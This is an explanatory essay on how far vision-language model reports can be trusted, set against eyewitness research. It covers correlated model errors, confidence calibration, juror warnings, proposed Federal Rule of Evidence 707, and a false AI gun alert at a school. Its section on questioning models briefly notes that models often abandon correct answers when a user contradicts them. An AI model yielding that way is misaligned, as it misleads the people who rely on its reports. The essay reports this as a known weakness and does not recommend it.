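Irrelevant text did much less harm to these two models than text that appeared to answer the question. After five reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 79% to 66%; it is an older open model.

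### Recording a reading before adding the context

Blind prompts leave out context that often helps. Radiologists usually read an X-ray with the patient's history and earlier scans. GPT-5 was right 16 percentage points more often with the text than with the X-ray alone. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, earlier reports would raise the models' average accuracy if slightly more than half of the reports were accurate, and draft notes would if only about a quarter were. Hospital records are probably right much more often than that, so withholding them would usually make the model's final answer worse.

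But a doctor who has already read the text learns little from an answer that repeats it. Suppose the text points to the right diagnosis 83% of the time and a blind reading of the X-ray is right 67% of the time, with unrelated errors. If the two agree, the odds that the diagnosis is right are

$$\frac{0.83}{0.17}\times\frac{0.67}{0.33}\approx 9.9$$

or about 91%. If they disagree, the chance that the text is right falls to 71%. The blind reading is less accurate than the text, but it tells the doctor when to be more or less sure.

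As a compromise, the user can first ask about the image alone, save the answer and its confidence, then supply the patient's history and ask again. The second answer may be the better guide to treatment, but the first shows what the image contributed, and any difference between them shows what the history changed.

Telling the model to be careful is a weaker safeguard. Lee and colleagues tried two instructions on 73 X-rays that GPT-5.5 had read correctly. When they added a misleading draft note and used the standard prompt, the model's answers were no longer correct for 77% of the X-rays. Telling it to treat the image as the primary evidence made almost no difference (75%). Telling it to prefer the image if the text disagreed reduced the figure to 41%. They didn't repeat the test with accurate text, so we don't know whether this instruction also makes the model ignore useful information.

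### When two reports are independent

Two reports are independent if, once we know what the image shows, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Reports can lose their independence either because one source learns what the other said or because both sources have the same weakness. Blind questioning prevents only the first problem.

Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same event, so each person saw some details the other didn't. Some pairs then discussed the event before each person took a memory test alone. Of the witnesses who had discussed it, 71% reported at least one detail they could have learned only from their partner. Investigators would have counted two reports of a detail that only one person had seen.

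An administrator can also carry information between witnesses. Douglass, Smith and Fraser-Thill found in 2005 that administrators who didn't know who the suspect was used one witness's confident choice to influence the next witness. Using a different administrator for each witness avoids this. The equivalent precaution for models is to keep one model's answer out of another's prompt.

The timing of agreement between witnesses also matters. The two women in the Ronald Cotton case picked different men at the live lineup, then agreed at the second trial, after a jury had convicted Cotton. That agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement at the lineup would have been.

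### How often models share errors

Models that never see each other's answers still share errors, partly because their developers use similar data and methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice text questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

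Shared errors make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't always select its answer.

The same problem affects questions about images. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 VLMs from eight families and estimated that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of *n* votes has correlation ρ, the votes are worth

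$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 17 models and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 2.9. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 3.3.

On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. Bugaud's simplest remedy has the models in each family vote among themselves, then counts one vote per family. This raised accuracy on these questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. Choosing models from different families is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* includes six questions on which three separately trained VLMs gave the same confident wrong answer while making little use of the image. The researchers selected these cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

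### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (81 ÷ 82).

Now suppose the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors. Both are wrong in 6% of cases. The second model makes its remaining errors, 4% of all cases, where the first is right, which leaves 86% in which both are right. When they agree, they are right 86 ÷ 92, or about 93%, of the time. In general, if each model has an error rate *e* and the second repeats a share *s* of the first one's errors,

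$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{1-2e+es}{1-2e+2es}$$

| Share of the first model's errors repeated | Correct when they agree | First model's errors revealed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 99% | 90% |
| 30% | 97% | 70% |
| 60% | 93% | 40% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

If the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors, agreement between them raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 90% to 93%.

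Kim and colleagues measured a different 60% from the one in this example, namely how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. That figure is always 100% when there are only two options, but with four, models that are both wrong may still disagree, so agreement is better evidence. If both are wrong in 6% of cases and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those, agreed answers are right 96% of the time.

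### Asking one model ten times

Agreement between repeated answers from one model can measure its confidence, but it doesn't corroborate the answer. Each time the model is asked about an image in a fresh context, it randomly samples an answer from the same probabilities. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, which may be wrong.

When two models are each right 90% of the time, the more consistent one can benefit less from repeated runs. If the first model makes random errors, each run has a 10% chance of being wrong on any image, and the majority of nine runs will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If the second model always misreads the same 10% of images in the same way, its nine runs will agree on every image, and the majority will still be right only 90% of the time.

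Real models make both random and fixed errors. A user can remove much of the random error by asking several times, and disagreement between runs is a useful warning. To find fixed errors, the user needs images with known answers or a different source of evidence. A second model may share the first one's errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 difficult text questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each usually repeated it across runs.

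### A second opinion with unrelated errors

A second report can be independent and still not be useful. In *Sharper Frames, Worse Rooms*, Dadajonov and Umarhojiyev (2026) studied software that reconstructs a room in 3D from a phone video. The software could use only 16 frames, and choosing the sharpest ones often produced bad results. Sharp frames tend to come from when the camera is moving slowly, so many of them show the same part of the room. In one bedroom, the 16 sharpest frames left out 192 degrees of the view.

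In all nine videos, the software's own consistency score tended to be higher when the reconstruction was worse. The score measures how well the frames agree where they overlap, and frames of the same wall agree very well.

The researchers then gave the same frames to a VLM, Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for the room's length and width and how likely its estimate was to be within 15% of the truth. Its errors were unrelated to those of the reconstruction (the correlation was −0.13, which could easily be due to chance), as someone would want from a second opinion. But the estimates were poor, with average errors of 18% to 27% depending on how the frames had been chosen. If the VLM and the reconstruction differed by 20%, a user couldn't tell which was wrong.

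The VLM's stated confidence didn't help show which of its estimates to trust. It was exactly 30% in 131 of 189 answers and never went below 25% or above 40%. The correlation between confidence and error was only 0.04.

Dadajonov and Umarhojiyev conclude that the VLM couldn't check the reconstruction, which is true for moderate errors. The VLM might still have caught the worst failures, in which the software produced rooms less than 90 centimeters wide, but a simple minimum-width rule would catch those too.

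The researchers had judged every error against a reconstruction made from all 200 available frames. In three rooms they could also measure the walls with a tape measure, which was a better check. The full reconstructions of those rooms were wrong by 8% to 12%, even though reconstructions from two separate halves of the frames differed from each other by only 0.3% to 1.1%.

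## How people and courts should use a stated confidence

Blind questioning and an early record of confidence make a report more trustworthy, but they help only if the recipient gives the report the right weight, and jurors often don't. In *Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, Cutler, Penrod and Dexter (1990) showed mock jurors a videotaped robbery trial and varied ten features of the crime and the identification, such as whether the robber wore a disguise and whether the lineup instructions were biased. Only the witness's confidence, which was either 80% or 100%, reliably affected verdicts.

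Jurors would be right to weigh a witness's confidence heavily if they heard only her first statement, made at a fair lineup. But they usually hear her at trial, months later, when other people may have raised her confidence. Smalarz and Wells showed people the testimony of witnesses who had received praise, and the viewers believed accurate and mistaken witnesses equally often.

### Warnings that lower trust in every witness

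Courts have tried to solve this by warning jurors. In July 2012 New Jersey released a detailed instruction for judges to read aloud, explaining how memory works and how lineups can go wrong. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it online with 335 people, who watched a murder trial of about 35 minutes in which the case depended on one eyewitness.

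In the weak version of the trial, the officer running the lineup knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions, gave no warning that the culprit might be absent, showed five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice. In the strong version, a blind officer gave the warning, showed eight photographs and offered no feedback. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one based on Florida's. These are the shares of jurors who voted to convict:

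| Instruction | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half, but about equally for good and bad procedures. Each group had only 80 to 88 jurors, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of ten points between weak and strong identifications. Convictions were also so rare under the instruction that they had little room to fall further in the weak case.

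An older and shorter warning, the *Telfaire* instruction, did worse in an experiment by Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe. Without the warning, 41% of mock jurors convicted when the identification was strong and 3% when it was weak. With it, the figures were 7% and 3%, so the warning removed most of the distinction that jurors made without it.

Teaching people what makes an identification reliable can work better than giving them standard instructions. Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students a written murder case, and some first saw 24 slides on the subject. With standard instructions, about 30% convicted whether the identification was weak or strong. After the slides, 16% convicted when it was weak and 55% when it was strong.

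Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may take a judge's long warning as a hint that this witness is unreliable. The slides came from researchers before the case began, so they carried no such hint. Jurors may also not know how to apply the warning. For example, the New Jersey text says that high stress impairs memory, but not how much stress counts as high. One proposal from Papailiou and colleagues is for judges to read only the parts of the warning that match an actual fault. A jury would then hear about blind administration only if the officer running the lineup knew who the suspect was.

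The 2012 text also tells jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy," and it applies this to what the witness said at the lineup. Later research supports that caution for confidence at trial, but not for a first statement made under pristine conditions. A juror who followed the instruction would discount some of the best evidence in the case.

### How people respond to an AI system's confidence

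People also tend to trust fluent answers from AI systems too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to text questions, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased their trust even though the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

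General safeguards have been less successful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images, then answer again after seeing a language model's advice. The researchers tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Similarly, the New Jersey instruction lowered trust in every identification.

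A simple reason may explain both results. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is the same on every answer, so it can't help a user find the wrong ones. Doubt that varies with the model's internal confidence can help, if that confidence is informative. In thick fog, for instance, several small models' internal confidence was uninformative.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the confidence an AI system displayed, and that this effect lasted after the system was gone. An organization that uses people to check a model's reports should therefore have them look at the image and record a judgment before they see the model's answer and confidence. Otherwise the check may mostly repeat the model's answer.

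### Testimony or an instrument reading

If a nurse says that a patient has a fever, a doctor who doubts it can ask how she knows. If a thermometer reads 39°C, the doctor asks whether it has been accurate on other patients. Courts treat human statements and instrument readings differently for similar reasons, and a VLM's report resembles both.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argued in *Epistemic Extendedness, Testimony, and the Epistemology of Instrument-Based Belief* (2012) that relying on a speaker differs from relying on an instrument such as a clock because the speaker has beliefs of her own, which may be well or badly founded, while the clock is only a mechanism. By that standard, a VLM is an instrument unless it has beliefs that can be judged in the same way, even if its sentences sound like a person's.

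In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argued that some machine outputs are claims that a jury must either believe or disbelieve, so courts need ways to test a machine's credibility. Courts could use methods other than the oath and cross-examination, such as giving opponents access to the machine before trial or letting them see its earlier outputs.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School goes further toward treating AI reports as testimony. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, he points out that no American rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbor had told the officer the same thing, the officer's account would be hearsay (an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts) and generally inadmissible. Bellin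 would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would still admit some AI statements, using the framework they already apply to human statements.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, doubts that hearsay law fits AI output. In its May report, it reasons that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

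A lawyer can question a VLM, but its answers would be a poor test of its first report, because models often abandon correct answers when a user contradicts them. An opposing expert can test the report better by running the same model again in fresh contexts, whereas a human witness cannot repeat a first identification this way. The expert can show the model the same image with a neutral question, add fillers, and ask the question with no image.

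Each view has its own demands, and each misses something:

| | Testimony | Instrument reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the court examines | This report | The system's results over many cases |
| What the other side needs | The image, the full conversation, every repeated answer, and a chance to question the source | Tests on similar images, with known error rates |
| What it can miss | A fluent report from a system that is usually wrong | A leading question that spoiled this report |

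A court needs both the model's error rate and a record of the conversation that produced the report. An error rate measured with neutral questions doesn't apply to a report that an investigator obtained by asking, "This is the suspect's car, isn't it?" Even if a complete record shows that the questions were neutral, the court still needs to know how often the model misreads license plates at night.

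### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony in American federal courts to be reliable, including testimony from an expert who relies on AI. It does not clearly cover AI output that reaches the jury without an expert, for example through an officer who ran a face recognition search but doesn't know how the system works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to cover such output.

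The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. That version covered "machine-generated evidence," a term most commenters found too broad. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also rejected the criticism that the rule would encourage parties to present AI evidence without an expert, because existing law already lets them.

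The revised draft of May 2026 refers to "artificial intelligence." It applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the output would fall under Rule 702 if a person testified to it. That party would have to show that the evidence

1. will help the judge or jury,
2. rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable use of those methods in this case.

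This would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances", the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

The draft's explanatory note mostly treats AI as an instrument. It tells courts to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether its training data represent the relevant population. But it also tells them to consider what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce the output, and it suggests that opponents could point to the system's earlier inconsistent answers, as they would with a witness.

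Draft Rule 707 might not cover many of the visual reports people request from a VLM. A witness doesn't need to be an expert to say that a car in a clear photograph is red, so Rule 702 would not normally apply to that statement, and Rule 707 would not apply if a model made it. A model's reading of a badly blurred license plate is more likely to count as expert work. But a model can be wrong about things any person could see, especially when a question presupposes them. Bellin's proposal would cover both kinds of statement, which is a strong argument for it.

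The note also recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable. This is sensible, but the New Jersey results suggest that a general warning like this might lower trust in good and bad AI evidence alike. It would be more useful to tell jurors how often the system is wrong about similar images when it states the same confidence.

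Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had consulted technology experts at a symposium, which Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* dates to October. Bellin's abstract says the proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the first version, but the committee was still studying the second. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was over three years from taking effect. That may be optimistic, because Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

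### How sure is sure enough

A judge who admits a report still leaves open what anyone should do about it. That depends on the probability that the report is true and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the thing reported is really there. Acting on the report has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm), and ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss). Acting is therefore better when

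$$p>\frac{C(\text{false alarm})}{C(\text{false alarm})+C(\text{miss})}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

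Here *p* is the chance that the report is true, not the confidence the model states. To estimate it, the user checks how often the model is right at that stated confidence and corrects for the base rate.

Suppose a railroad photographs train wheels and uses a model to look for cracks. Stopping a train needlessly costs $20,000, and missing a crack costs $180,000 on average. The railroad should therefore stop a train when the probability of a crack is above 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 180,000), or 10%. The model reports a crack with 90% confidence, and it is well calibrated on a test set in which half the wheels were cracked. If only one wheel in a hundred is cracked in service, the corrected probability is about 8%, so the railroad should not stop the train on this report alone.

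It has a third option, which is to have an inspector look at the wheel. If this costs *R* and the inspector is always right, it is the best choice when

$$\frac{R}{C(\text{miss})}<p<1-\frac{R}{C(\text{false alarm})}$$

If an inspection costs $500, the railroad inspects at any probability between 0.3% and 97.5%. It ignores the report below that range and stops the train at once above it.

Real inspectors make mistakes, and if this one is wrong 5% of the time about both cracked and sound wheels, the band shrinks to between about 0.9% and 66%. The upper limit falls the most because wrongly clearing a cracked wheel is the more expensive mistake. The corrected 8% is still well inside the band, so the inspector should look. A railroad that took the stated 90% at face value would have stopped the train without an inspection.

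The band is useful only if the model's confidence varies. If the model states 90% confidence for every wheel, all its reports of cracks get the same treatment, and the railroad has to sort them some other way.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert's false gun alert about a bag of Doritos in Baltimore County, Maryland, on the evening of October 20, 2025, passed through several people on its way to the police, as a VLM's report might. Particle News gives these times from the school district's records:

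| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | The district's safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the possible gun |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

Omnilert employs people to check images before an alert goes out. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) summarizes a complaint in which four current and former students allege that these reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the mistake. No court has tested this claim or the complaint's 90% figure for the software's confidence.

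The district's safety staff then reviewed the alert and canceled it within two minutes, so the second human check worked. Eleven minutes later, according to a police statement reported by ArcaMax, the principal contacted a school resource officer (a police officer assigned to schools). The complaint describes at least six police cars and many officers with their guns drawn. Police handcuffed and searched the students and found no weapon. The complaint alleges that an officer explained afterwards, "it's the Omnilert."

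People checked the machine's report twice in this incident, and the second check was right, so the common demand that a person check the machine had already been met. The missing safeguard was a reliable way to get the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert and to stop anyone from acting on the alert. The students' lawyers make a similar point on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page, where they blame gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it. The complaint also alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The cancellation suggests that this goes too far, because the district had a procedure for checking alerts and it produced the right answer.

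The report may also have gained credibility as people passed it on. By 7:23 the police had a warning from a detection system, a principal and a fellow officer, all based on one image. Nobody who passed it on had reported seeing a gun. If the dispatcher had asked whether anyone had seen the weapon in person and whether the alert was still active, the answers would have removed most of the reason to send armed officers.

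The decision rule also suggests different thresholds for different actions. Missing a real gun could be catastrophic, and ArcaMax notes that an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending a staff member to check a camera feed for nothing. Then someone should check whenever the chance of a gun exceeds 0.1%. If sending armed police to confront an unarmed teenager is a tenth as bad as missing a gun, the chance should exceed 9% before they go. Because guns are so rare on school cameras, a detector's stated confidence of 90% may correspond to a real probability below 1%, which would justify checking the feed but not sending armed police. The probability was even lower after the safety staff had canceled the alert.

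The district and an Omnilert spokesperson both said the system had operated as designed and blamed poor lighting for the mistake. The district ordered annual retraining and clarified what principals and resource officers should do about alerts after hours. The students want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. With training alone, the next cancellation would still depend on a busy principal noticing it. Software could instead send the cancellation automatically to everyone who received the alert, mark the original image as withdrawn, and show dispatchers the alert's current status before they send anyone.
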